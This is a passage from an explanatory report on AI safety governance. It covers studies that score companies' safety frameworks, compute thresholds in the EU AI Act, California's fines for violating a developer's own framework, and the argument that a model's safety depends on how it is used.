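Developers set most of these thresholds for themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across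 the industry.

The scores measure companies' written frameworks as of 2025. Some companies have since revised theirs, and what companies do may differ from what they write. Stelling and colleagues concede that some discretion may be practical while so much is uncertain. They calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard. Companies can act more cautiously than their policies require, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but outsiders can't rely on that.

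Laws only partly reduce this discretion. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its framework, but the developer writes that framework. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for common thresholds, which would also reduce the disadvantage of being more cautious than competitors. The proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check.

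Some legal thresholds depend on how much computation was used in training rather than on tested ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, then adds a technique that improves some tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. On those tasks, the model performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, though its training stayed below it. Better data or algorithms can have the same effect.

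One argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, whereas tests need a trained model. Computation is also harder to hide than an ability. Thresholds therefore work reasonably well for deciding which models need close examination, provided that models below them aren't assumed to be safe. The EU's AI Act also allows regulators to designate models below its threshold as posing systemic risk.

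Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and the model that writes it often lacks the information to distinguish the two. Defences such as email filters, which have more of the context, may work better than trying to make a model that nobody can misuse.

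The evidence on laboratory work and the 2026 incidents supports much of this. High scores on virology questions did not mean that novices could complete the laboratory tasks, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The definition of a safety case that Anthropic adopts from the UK AI Safety Institute already reflects this, since it requires evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

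Testing the model is still useful. A model that can't write an exploit under any conditions won't write one for a criminal, while one that can may need safeguards in many contexts at once. Defences outside the model also take time to build. The organisations that maintain browsers and operating systems can't repair every flaw on the day a new model can exploit them, so they benefit from knowing what it can do before the public gets access.
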